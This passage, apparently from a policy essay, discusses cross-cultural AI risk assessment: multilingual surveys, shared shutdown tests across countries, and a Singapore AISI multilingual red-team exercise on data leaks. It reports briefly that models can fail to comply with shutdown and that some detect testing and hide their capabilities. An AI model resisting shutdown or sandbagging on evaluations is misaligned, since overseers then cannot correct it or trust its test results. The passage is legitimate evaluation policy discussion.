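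Surveys in local languages would reach people whom English surveys miss. But words such as *anquan* have no exact English equivalent, so experts might answer slightly different questions unless the organisers asked about specific events. In a Delphi study, the team would also have to translate everyone's reasons quickly between rounds, without making them sound stronger or weaker.

The most promising remedy is to agree on how to measure AI systems and let each community judge what the results mean. Laboratories in Britain, China, India and Kenya could run the same shutdown test in several languages and publish how often each model failed to comply. Each country could then set its own severity grades and threshold for action. Small versions of this already exist. Singapore AISI describes an exercise in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English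 and regional languages and found inconsistent protection. Singapore and South Korea have also jointly tested whether AI agents can do routine work without leaking data.

Values would still affect the choice of tests. A laboratory with a limited budget has to choose among tests for power-seeking, caste bias and unlawful political content, and each would please a different government. A fair arrangement might let every region choose some of the tests, although the laboratories with the most computing power would run most of them.

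The measurements may also be wrong. The Singapore organisers warn that some models can now detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Laboratory results are a poor guide to how a system will behave in a clinic with one nurse and frequent power cuts. No test can show how likely an unprecedented disaster is, so an assessment would still need forecasts for the worst cases. If the organisers kept those forecasts separate from the severity grades, a reader in any country could replace the grades and work out a new ranking.
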